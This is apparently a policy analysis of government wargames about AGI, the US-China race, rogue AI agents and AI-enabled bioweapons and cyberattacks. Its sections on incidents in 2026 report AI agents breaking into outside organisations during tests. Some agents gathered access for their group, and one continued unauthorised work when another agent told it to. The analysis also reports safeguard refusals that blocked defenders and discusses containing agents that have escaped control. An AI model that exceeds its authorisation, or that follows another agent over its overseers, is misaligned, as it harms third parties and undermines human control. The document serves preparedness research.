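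The scenario got the date and scale wrong, but it did better on the kind of problem, since agents breaking into outside systems became a real concern within months. A detailed story will nearly always fail as a prediction, because each added detail makes the whole less likely. It seems fairer to ask whether the needs that players identified would have mattered in the real case. Players wanted a quick way to analyse what an AI model was doing, and thought this might require partnerships with AI companies. That would have been relevant in July 2026, though their plans for switching off robots and vehicles would not have been.

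RAND's assumption that little else would change is harder to judge. Water systems and government departments probably did stay much the same over less than a year, but AI changed so much that a player's understanding of "today's technology" from spring 2025 was out of date by the winter.

### Premises and forecasts

The timelines in these exercises are assumptions that players accept so that the discussion can begin, so a RAND scenario with a robot insurgency by early 2026 does not mean that RAND expected one. A forecast is a claim about how likely something is, and events can show it to be badly calibrated. Girven writes of RAND's series that "the goal is not prediction but preparedness". Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to put aside the question of what is most likely and to ask "What if they occurred?"

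Defence planners routinely prepare for events they consider unlikely. Sarma and colleagues point out that a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 deserves a full plan even if planners think it improbable. They recommend choosing AI scenarios that are plausible, have serious consequences and would be hard to handle, especially where preparation is poor. They add that plans for a difficult case often work well in an easier one.

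However, a scenario has to be plausible, so its premise needs some forecast to support it. Smith and colleagues justify the near date by the rapid improvement of AI, which is a claim about the real world. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 percent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible not to plan. Spread evenly over the five years, that is a 1 to 1.5 percent chance in a window of 12 to 18 months. A government might still think this worth a few afternoons of its officials' time, but it would be a much weaker reason to spend billions on measures that only make sense if the crisis comes next year.

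Predd and colleagues found that players' recommendations also depend on how much time they think is left. In a crisis a year away, players will tend to ask for things a government can have ready in a year. Slower projects, such as redesigning industrial machinery so that people can run it by hand, may do more good if AGI is ten years off, but a near date gives players little reason to propose them. Backcasting could correct this if the organisers took players back several years.

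Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments tie different decisions to different evidence, adjusting security measures as AI gains dangerous abilities and employment policy as effects on jobs appear. They also propose warning signs, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects without help, that should prompt officials to rethink any plan that assumes advanced AI is far off. An organiser could use the same signs to decide when to hold the next exercise, which would be a firmer basis than a fixed interval.

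### Whether near dates persuade players

Officials who accept a premise for two hours may leave believing it, because imagining an event in detail can make it feel more likely. RAND's expert briefings add to the realism. The date in RAND's scenario moves forward with the calendar, so someone who plays every year will always face a crisis about a year away. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis, based on limited data, which found a similar pattern among earlier AI forecasters, who tended to predict AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they made the forecast.

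Some organizations that host these exercises also make forecasts. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years, also offers a tabletop exercise, according to its *About Us* page. Its players have good reason to treat the setting as a prediction. Sarma and colleagues report that the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 by late 2025, so anyone who left a session with the original date in mind would now have an earlier estimate than his.

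If exercises do change participants' expectations, they could have wider consequences. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts influence what they predict, because optimistic ones attract money and talent and make regulators see the matter as urgent. Their example is Moore's Law, an observation about computer chips that the industry turned into a schedule. Senior officials who come to believe AGI is a year away might rush to fund safety work or to beat China to it.

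There is no good evidence that the exercises change when players expect AGI to arrive. Smith and colleagues describe no questionnaire before or after play, Cass-Beggs and da Mota report no poll, and no organiser appears to have published a before-and-after survey of players' timelines. Many of RAND's players were already interested in AI and may have expected AGI soon before they played.

Organisers could cheaply survey players to test whether a scenario's date affects when they expect AGI. They could ask for the probability that AGI will exist within two years and within ten, before the briefing, at the end of the exercise, and six months later. Since RAND runs the same scenario with many groups, it could also randomly assign some groups a crisis next year and others a crisis in 2035. If the probabilities rose only in the groups with the earlier crisis, that would suggest that the date had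 influenced players. A similar rise in both would be harder to interpret, because players might have learned something about AI, and an official who had never thought about AGI could well make a better estimate by expecting it sooner.

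## When a company or China says AGI is near

In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, players advise the president on two claims about AGI that they cannot check. Each of the six runs opened with a report from US intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company told the government that it had passed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI, and asked for direct government support.

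RAND invented both events, including the 12-month deadline. The Chinese programme would be a sharp change from the policy described in *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes's August 2026 report for CNAS. Stokes considered four interpretations of what China is doing about AGI and concluded that a messy mixture of all four fits best. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley's, and it may never do so.

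### Checking the claims

Predd and colleagues report that players saw they had to judge technical claims in both turns. In the first turn, the deadline implies such a claim. Spies might learn that Chinese leaders have approved a programme and how much money it has, but that would not show that the plan will work. The leaders could sincerely believe in a date that their engineers will miss.

The company's claim is easier to test because the technology exists and is in the United States. Government experts could examine it if the company gave them access. But the company wants something from the government and chose the threshold itself, so officials would need to know whether the system met it and whether that means much.

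At a January 2026 meeting with lawmakers, participants called definitions of AI based on benchmarks (standard tests with scores) a poor guide to strategic risk (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). They preferred to ask whether a system can automate a large part of research and development, work on its own for long periods, or affect military outcomes. Those questions would help a president's advisers more than an argument over the word "AGI". A system that could do most of its maker's research might increase the company's lead every month, while one that tops every test but needs a person to correct it every hour would probably change little between the United States and China that year.

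Officials would find it much harder to test a Chinese system. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk that the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published, compares the problem with nuclear weapons. A bomb programme needs enrichment plants and leaves traces of radiation, while AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of sites around the world already have.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is more hopeful about detection in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. It argues that if AI takes months or years to go from roughly human ability to something far stronger, a rival will have time to notice the trend. An unexpected leap, perhaps from a new algorithm, could still surprise the rival, but steady progress so far makes that less likely. The argument is about China's view of American progress. American officials watching China have one advantage,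 because Chinese companies have been releasing increasingly capable open-weight models, as CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) notes. Anyone can download and test these models, which reveal a good deal about Chinese AI in general, though a secret state programme is unlikely to publish its best work.

Stokes raises the possibility that AGI could emerge so gradually that nobody could observe the moment it arrives. In RAND's script, a fictional company gives the players a definite event to react to, but real officials might get a series of ambiguous reports, each only slightly more alarming than the last.

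### Whether being first would last

Players also debated exactly how the United States would be worse off if China reached AGI before an American company did. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether the first country to get there would keep its lead and what that country could gain from AGI in the long run.

The main argument that a lead in AGI would last is that AGI could speed up AI research, widening the gap until the leader also had better weapons and a stronger economy. Players who accepted this argument had reason to treat a Chinese deadline of 12 months as an emergency.

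Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically make a country more powerful. The country would have to find tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives, and this would not always work. He lists five ways in which AGI could shift the balance between the two countries: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects at home and abroad. Loss of control could hurt the country that built the AGI, and so could the political effects if mass unemployment or unrest followed. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable a rival's nuclear arsenal before the rival noticed and acted, so the leader might be richer and better armed without being able to dictate terms.

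A lead is still valuable, because economic and military advantages matter even when they fall well short of dominance. But only near-dominance could justify measures that risk war, so the case for extreme action depends on the strongest and least certain version of the first-mover argument.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that an all-out race for AGI, driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage, would itself threaten American security. Governments that expect to lose everything by coming second will take risks to avoid it, even if that expectation is wrong.

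### Racing, countering China or seeking an understanding

The players' recommendations followed from two separate disagreements, one of which was about which danger mattered more. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter the Chinese programme or speed up American work. Those who emphasised AI safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China, for the sake of people's longer-term security.

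The other disagreement was about the kind and size of the first-mover advantage. Players' views on this determined how much risk they would accept, and so how seriously they took measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more likely or harder to contain.

Players who believed in a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which Predd and colleagues found would require bypassing the government's traditional processes. If the first mover's lead is permanent, the government can't recover a month spent on reviews between departments, but it can correct most mistakes made in haste. Because players defined AGI differently, two people could hear the same announcement and disagree about whether there was time for a normal review.

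This reasoning has two weak points. First, some hasty mistakes are also permanent, such as provoking a war or giving a company secrets that China then steals. Second, checking the claim takes time, so a company that says it has AGI gives officials a reason to skip the tests that would show whether the urgency is real. A government that dropped everything else might still insist on those tests, since a few days with the system could show whether the rest of the plan made sense.

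An AI strong enough to defeat another great power would also be strong enough to ruin its own country if it escaped control. Players who recommend a race because they expect AGI to be overwhelmingly powerful should therefore want more safeguards than those who expect it to be merely useful. In Two Moonshots, however, belief in a decisive advantage and concern about safety pulled players in opposite directions, perhaps because each measure offered a choice between going faster and going more carefully.

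The players who wanted an understanding with China needed China to want one as well. RAND researchers who built a game-theory model of the race concluded that incentives will keep favouring faster development until the countries can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the global risks. Common knowledge requires each government to recognise the dangers, know that the other recognises them, and know that the other knows this. A private offer to slow down would not be enough, since Beijing might see it as a way to protect an American lead. The researchers acknowledge that their model leaves out much of the real competition, but it explains why goodwill on one side would probably fail.

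Stokes expects rivalry and coordination to remain in tension and advises policymakers to manage both. He wants diplomatic channels specifically for AGI, and points out that the prospects improved after the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to arrange further talks. Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt, which it could do without China's consent, without trusting China and without winning the race. They draw on the Cold War, when each side built nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, which reduced the benefit of striking first. Companies and data centres that could withstand an attack might likewise reduce the temptation to attack them.

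### Money, power and data for the companies

When players discussed what was holding AI companies back, they often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations. They also saw ways to give AI laboratories exclusive access to data, including proprietary, sensitive and even classified government holdings. A company that has AGI could still need government help, because running many copies of a powerful system takes many chips and a lot of electricity, and the company would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

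Players also wanted the government to have the expertise to follow advanced AI at home and abroad, and a framework for its dealings with the companies. Girven adds that the need for rapid analysis of threats from AI and the ability to act very quickly also came up across the runs. These requests seem sensible whichever side of the argument about China is right, because officials would need to examine a company's claim before either subsidising the company or telling Beijing that the danger was serious enough for both countries to slow down.

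The two kinds of request could conflict. Once a government has funded a laboratory and given it classified data, its officials have a stake in the laboratory's success and may be slower to say that its system is not AGI. The people who test the claim should probably not work for the office that provides the support.

Real companies already combine forecasts with requests to Washington. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, by which time it expects "transformative AI systems to have arrived", along with a list of what it says the United States must do to stay ahead. It says export controls on chips have held Chinese laboratories back, but that those laboratories have kept close partly through loopholes in the controls and by extracting the abilities of American models. RAND's fictional company goes further, saying it already has AGI and asking for direct help. Even in Anthropic's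 milder case, officials would have to separate what the company knows about its technology from what would benefit its business.

### The exercise that CNAS recommends

Stokes's report divides the future into four phases, in which both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, or both do. He proposes an exercise on when and how to stop China, covering the phases before China has AGI. In case China gets it first, he recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology.

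The possible interventions include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes, according to The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). Stokes told an online event that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps. Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) quotes his view that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He notes that conventional weapons could destroy data centres but calls bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French site Developpez.com.

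In his report, Stokes supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks what would follow. He does not predict whether or when it will arrive, although Wilkins writes that the report assumes AGI is inevitable. Headlines presented the report as a call to consider bombing China, but participants in an exercise on "when and how" to intervene could also conclude that the United States should not.

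No one, including CNAS, appears to have published an account of running this exercise. Two Moonshots comes close, but its players discussed how to counter a Chinese programme without a Chinese opponent. Jake Sullivan's classified White House exercise may have come closer. Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* describes it as covering everything from trade wars to real wars, and possibly the arrival of AGI.

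There are serious objections to the military option. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said in an article carried by The Star that striking data centres over how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness", because it could start a war between two nuclear powers. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run Global Times, replied to Stokes that China would retaliate with missiles against the American mainland, not just in the Asia-Pacific, according to the Taiwanese outlet SETN. Hu does not speak for the government, and a threat in the press is easy to make, but a one-sided exercise would leave out this kind of response.

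Another objection to a strike follows from Stokes's own analysis, in which AGI might arrive unobserved and might not bring dominance. The United States could therefore start a war over a programme that was years from success, or that would never have given China much. The strike might not end the programme either, since engineers can copy a trained model to another site. Stokes accepts that agencies would have to work out which buildings to hit and weigh the danger of a general war.

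The same principle would allow attacks on the United States. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already described a world in which rivals sabotage any country that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, a form of deterrence they compare to mutual assured destruction. American companies are some months ahead of China's, so an American target is currently more likely. In Two Moonshots, Beijing might well see government support for a company that says it has AGI as such a bid, and players who recommended that support would be exposing the company to sabotage.

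Daniel Remler, a colleague of Stokes at CNAS, argues in another of its reports that policymakers should measure the absolute risks of Chinese AI and stop asking who is ahead. On that view, they should act when a Chinese model has a specific dangerous ability, whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

These objections are much stronger against a strike than against an exercise about one. A government that has never examined the idea might improvise a strike in a real crisis, when the president is demanding options and the intelligence is only partly correct. The exercise would need a Chinese team that can retaliate and intelligence that sometimes turns out to be false. Some groups should also play the reverse case, in which China is deciding whether to attack an American company that has just announced AGI.

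## When AI agents act outside anyone's control

Players in Robot Insurgency had to advise the president on a cyberattack before anyone knew that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it, whereas players in Two Moonshots knew which country or company had made the claim they were judging.

Smith and colleagues chose this plot to cover both a state using AI agents in a large cyberattack and loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot stop them. An agent that had escaped control would at first act through computer networks, so to outsiders it could look much like a state's weapon. Smith and colleagues admit that nobody knows what form a real loss of control would take.

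### Why everything depended on the culprit

All four groups spent part of turn 1 on who was most likely to be responsible, and their answers led to very different advice.

- **China.** Players considered this an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would stop Beijing from moving elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists.** Players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
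- **A rogue AI agent.** Players wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before the agent spread.

A government that rushes forces towards Taiwan will struggle to get Beijing's help with a shared emergency in the same week. If Washington blamed China for something AI agents had done, it would be threatening the country whose help it most needed while the agents kept spreading. If it blamed AI agents for a Chinese attack, it might end up explaining its defences to the attacker.

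The possible culprits also overlap. A Chinese laboratory could lose control of an agent it had built to attack American networks, and then "China" and "a rogue agent" would both be correct answers to who was responsible. The players seem to have seen this problem, because they asked for ways to trace an agent to its origin or owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

Players in every session also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. They said uncertainty about this would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. Slow attribution makes this worse, because the president would have the least information when the pressure to act was greatest.

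The players therefore looked for no-regret options, which they would take whoever was responsible. They named three:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

Isolating a data centre could cut off banks or hospitals that rely on it, and the players asked for estimates of the social and economic harm that emergency measures would cause. Stronger defences take months or years to build, so most of their benefit comes from building them before an attack.

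### What the players wanted to have ready

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if AI agents had spread as far as turn 2 described. The script fixed that spread in advance, so their pessimism follows largely from the premise. Still, it led them to concentrate on what the government should build beforehand.

| What players asked for | Sessions that raised it |
|---|---|
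| Rapid analysis of AI-enabled cyberattacks, to find out who is behind them | All four |
| Targeted shutdown of machines connected to networks | All four |
| Backup systems for infrastructure such as finance, food and health care | All four |
| A way to counterattack a rogue AI agent | All four |
| A back channel to China about rogue AI, and plans for wider cooperation | All four |
| A plan for developing AI defences quickly during a cyberattack | All four, though only some players |
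| A strategy for messages to the public | Two |
| Communications that the attacker has not compromised | One |
| Ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis | No count given |
| Rules of engagement for autonomous AI agents | No count given |

The number of sessions that raise an issue is a poor guide to its importance. Only one of the four groups pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Yet all four recommended large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments, and those plans would fail immediately without trusted communications.

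Some requests would be very hard to meet. Many robots in the United States come from abroad, so a targeted shutdown would need the cooperation of foreign manufacturers. Some players thought the shutdown switches would have to be built into the hardware, since an attacker who controlled a robot's software could make it ignore a command to turn off.

The players' ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would wreck the systems that the players also wanted to back up. A month after the after-action report came out, Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote it, published *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). It examines the feasibility and risks of a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. Vermeer chose measures that one country could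 in principle carry out quickly, without the international cooperation that the players considered vital.

The agents in the scenario never communicated, so players had to guess at their goals. They asked for a better understanding of a rogue agent's possible motives and psychology, partly so that somebody could try to talk to it.

The exercise could not expose a weakness in the back channel to China, because the turn 2 briefing told players that AI agents were responsible. Chinese leaders would have only Washington's word for that, and might suspect it was an excuse for American interference in their networks. A call in a crisis would have a better chance of working if the two governments had already agreed on what evidence each would accept.

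Two groups discussed the public's role, and neither reached agreement. Some players thought the threat might call for something like civil defence, in which people might even destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that vigilantes could make the damage worse by wrecking equipment needed to end the crisis. Both groups agreed that the government would need effective messages either way.

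The case against asking the public to smash machines seems stronger, because the players had already admitted that the government did not know which systems were vulnerable. The public would know even less about whether a delivery robot was dangerous. But officials can't write the messages in advance until they decide whether to ask, and people may not wait for instructions if machines have just killed 26 people.

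### "No plan, no manual"

In the Institute for Security and Technology's April 2025 simulation, teams first received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. The organisers, Mariami Tkeshelashvili and Jennifer Tang, then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a hint that China might have reached AGI. The teams had to decide how to verify the intelligence, how to contain the problem and what response would be proportionate.

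One attendee, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these situations, and that it seemed impossible to write one that covered every threat. The organisers concluded that current models of crisis response may not be equipped for the speed and ambiguity of AI-driven threats.

Huang's remark is weak evidence about what governments have prepared, because one attendee at a symposium might not know about classified plans. His doubt about writing a complete manual is more useful, because it also applies to the separate playbooks that RAND's players asked for. Each playbook would help only if the crisis resembled the one its writers had in mind. No-regret options partly avoid this problem, since officials can use them before they know what kind of crisis they face. IST's account does not record what the teams decided, so readers cannot check whether they reached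 similar answers.

### Escapes in 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. The company had stopped the intrusion and told law enforcement. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company had found no tampering with the public AI models on its platform. It did not know which model had powered the attack.

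OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability. That same day, members of Congress were playing the CSIS wargame, in which the attacker was the Chinese state.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July and found the connection to Hugging Face a day later. By then Hugging Face had gone public. One OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but the staff who handled a related problem in early July did not understand its significance.

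Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems by themselves. It was not the first to happen. In June an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament:

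| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent researching medical spending enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past agent activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, find the email in a daily check |
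| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator |

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response when he made the breach public (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI published its long account of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, after it had recorded the Medicare breach and before it told Australia.

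The OpenAI disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. An older model concluded that its target was real and carried on, while the newest one reached the same conclusion and stopped. Rigsby's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* reports that Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, from January, in test sessions that the first review had missed.

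Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had also failed to disclose that a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki site. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters broke the story.

### Where the scenario was close and where it missed

Players in RAND's exercise didn't have to detect the attack themselves, because it had already killed people and they received an intelligence assessment at the start of the meeting. The real incidents did little visible damage, so several went undetected for weeks or months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had noticed nothing, and the Australian government learned of its breach from an email.

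In those cases, the most important decision was a company's choice to tell someone. None of the seven capabilities or five playbooks that Smith and colleagues list covers when an AI developer must report an escape, or to whom. The gap is understandable, because the agents' origin was not part of the scenario. IST's simulation began more realistically, with a loss of control inside a laboratory.

Covino and colleagues think the Hugging Face case probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the AI laws of California, Illinois and New York. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the case shows the need for better information-sharing requirements. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan, 2026) recommends mandatory reporting that would include incidents with models a company uses only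 internally.

Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI-related cyber risks, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The recommendations include having officials consider deadlines for reporting, but the review creates no duty to report.

The scenario has also been wrong so far about how AI agents spread. The agents that attacked Hugging Face never left OpenAI's computers, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out, so somebody could always have cut the power. No model copied itself out of the company's computers in Anthropic's three July cases either. In each case, a single company could therefore shut down the agents.

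OpenAI estimates that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI staff must now pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is a playbook for targeted shutdown, though much smaller than the one the players had in mind.

If a model did copy itself to outside computers, the scenario's problem would return. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments better protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. This would help keep an incident at the stage where someone can still switch the model off.

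RAND's players were more accurate about attribution. They had predicted that the government would depend on information from the owners of affected networks and might need partnerships with AI laboratories. Hugging Face worked out quickly that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was or whether anyone had given the order. The company reconstructed the attack from its own records, and the developer identified the culprit.

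The case also ended well because the developer was an American company that found the evidence and admitted responsibility. Hugging Face's chief executive then said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If the agents had belonged to a secretive state laboratory, or had run on a downloaded open-weight model, what happened might have stayed unclear for months. Covino and colleagues expect detection and attribution to get harder as open-weight models improve.

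The players' question about an agent's psychology also proved practical. OpenAI could read the reasoning its agents wrote down as they worked, which gave investigators far more information than the silent agents in the scenario provided. In July the company described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, but its August account was more complicated. It described some agents that had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access that might be useful to the group, and others that refused to take part because they judged the hacking unethical. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code and paused, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. A government trying to predict or negotiate with such a group could not assume that all the agents had the same motive.

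RAND's players were right that defenders would need AI of their own. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. But the American models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone launching one. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. The players had asked for a plan to develop defensive AI during an attack, whereas Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model beforehand.

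Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that a ban on Chinese models would have left the company without the tool that worked. He accepts that such models could contain hidden flaws that an attacker might exploit later, so the case is a reason to test them carefully before relying on them. The case also complicates the choice between confronting and cooperating with China that divided RAND's players. They expected Chinese help to require diplomacy, and the United States did announce a channel with Beijing for AI incidents in September 2026. But in July, an American company had already got useful help from a Chinese product without either government's involvement.

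## When AI is used for cyberattacks or biological weapons

In Robot Insurgency, nobody had ordered the attack. Other exercises deal with people who use AI to cause harm, or to make something dangerous that they then lose control of. Officials have more options in these cases, because they can restrict the AI, pursue its users, or make the likely targets harder to damage. Players' preferences among these options varied considerably between exercises, and much of the variation comes from what the organisers wrote into the script.

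### A pandemic that starts by accident

In RAND's Viral Uplift exercise, the Principals Committee must respond to a pandemic started by the accidental escape of an AI-generated virus, while several governments and non-state groups race to acquire similar weapons. Over ten runs, Shenk and colleagues found that players' advice repeatedly depended on the same few judgments.

One question was whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. A force multiplier would help people who could already make a biological weapon do it faster or better, so intelligence agencies could keep watching the same states and groups. A game changer would also allow people without that background to make one, so the agencies would no longer have a reliable list of suspects.

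The evidence from outside the exercise is mixed. Steph Guerra, the lead author of RAND work on safeguards, told Axios that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), these advances also mean that more people might be able to build a biological weapon, from lone individuals to state-backed groups. As of August 2026, the technology had not reached the level in the scenario, in Guerra's view, though it was moving in that direction.

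Players also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular threat actors. Pursuing particular groups works when there are few of them and somebody knows who they are. Restricting a model affects everyone who might misuse it, including people no agency has heard of, but it also affects legitimate users. Guerra told Axios that some of the technology that helps find new drugs could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Shenk and colleagues report the same tension between security and scientific and commercial progress. This tension would be especially strong in this scenario, because a government fighting a pandemic needs its drug researchers to work as fast as they can.

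The remaining judgment was where to set the thresholds for escalation and deterrence, which is difficult here because the release was an accident. Threats of punishment influence people's decisions, and nobody decided to release this virus. The United States could still threaten any government that builds such a weapon, but it would have to say beforehand whether it would respond to possession, accidental release, or only deliberate use. It would also have to establish who made the virus. If it punished an accident as severely as an attack, a government that had lost control of a virus would have a strong reason to hide it when other countries most needed to know.

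Better biological surveillance and early warning ranked highest among the proposed capabilities. Other proposals included monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities and doing more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Early warning is a good candidate for a no-regret option because it would help against a natural outbreak, an accident or an attack. But a government that learns of an outbreak a week sooner benefits only if it has tests, medicines and a plan to use in that week.

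According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the report by Shenk and colleagues, containing advanced AI capabilities looked likely to be infeasible, and players consistently preferred to build resilience through medical countermeasures, partnerships with companies and better detection of threats. The exercises also pointed to a need for both restrictions on AI and action against malicious actors, according to the summary.

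The script still pushed participants towards resilience. When the briefing opens, the virus is already spreading and other groups are trying to copy the method. Restricting AI models at that point can't help the people who are ill, and its effect on the other groups is uncertain. A session set two years earlier, before the virus appeared, might have produced much more interest in what the models should be allowed to do. A preference for medicines and early warning during a pandemic is therefore weak evidence that officials think restrictions are a poor policy in general.

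### The national champion that criminals misused

The European exercises put the AI developer at the centre of the crisis. Shamir and colleagues drew on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI risks. In their scenario, the government has publicly backed and funded the developer of FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals are now using for large-scale cyberattacks. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers and had to decide what to do.

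In the first turn the government had some power over the developer, but using it meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee something it had paid for, and damaging an asset it regarded as strategic. Players in Two Moonshots had recommended giving AI companies money, energy and data. The European officials were in effect playing a later stage of that policy, after the developer had received support and its product had become a problem.

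They also had no trustworthy way to measure how dangerous the model was, so they relied on the developer's own assessment. That assessment might be biased, because a company that expects the government to restrict its main product has a reason to describe the risk as manageable. But the company may also know more about the model than anyone else, and a government that ignored its evidence would be even less informed.

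Officials first had to decide whether they were in a crisis. Criminals attack computer networks every day, so even when attacks are increasing, no single one may clearly mark the change from a police matter to a national emergency. Without a trigger agreed in advance, players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. This problem did not arise in Robot Insurgency, because its scenario opened with 26 deaths.

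The officials got further than RAND's American players had in Robot Insurgency on what to tell the public. They found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than either a broad warning or silence. Such information is easier to provide when criminals are attacking computer systems than when machines are killing people in the street, since a hospital or a bank can act on a technical notice and most individuals can't. The officials also discussed whether to share threat intelligence only within a small group of trusted countries or more widely, including with potential adversaries. Wide sharing protects more networks from criminals who work across borders, but it shows a rival what the government can detect.

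### What the open-weight rival took away

The second turn introduced a competitor to FlowGPT with the same abilities, few safety constraints and open weights. This removed the leverage officials had in the first turn.

This is because the developer of a closed model runs it on computers it controls, so it can watch for suspicious requests, close a criminal's account, add safeguards quickly or withdraw the model. A government can get all of this done by pressuring one company. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, criminals can run their own copies, remove any safeguards and work without an account that could be closed. Even if the developer then cooperated fully with the authorities, the copies would still be in circulation.

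Shamir and colleagues list six priorities from the discussions. Most would still be useful after the open-weight release, but one depends heavily on a developer needing something from the state. The right-hand column of the table is an assessment based on how open-weight models work, not a conclusion the officials reached.

| Officials' priority | How well it works against a model anyone can download |
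|---|---|
| Agreed thresholds for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis | As well as before, since the trigger can be the harm done and not the product used |
| Reviews of how exposed infrastructure and government systems are | More valuable, because defending the targets is most of what remains |
| Independent ability to evaluate the risks of AI | Easier to use, because the evaluators can download the model too |
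| Targeted messages to the most exposed organisations | As well as before |
| International frameworks that can start working quickly | Useful for preventing a release or sharing warnings, but unable to recall copies |
| Regular information from developers, with public funding and procurement as leverage | Poorly, unless the developer wants public money or contracts |

The exception matters because officials in the first turn depended on whatever the company chose to tell them, and the remedy for that was also information from developers. Public money gives a government leverage over its own national champion but almost none over a foreign company that publishes its work for free. An office that can test models itself is a better investment than funding a champion, because it is useful with both kinds of developer.

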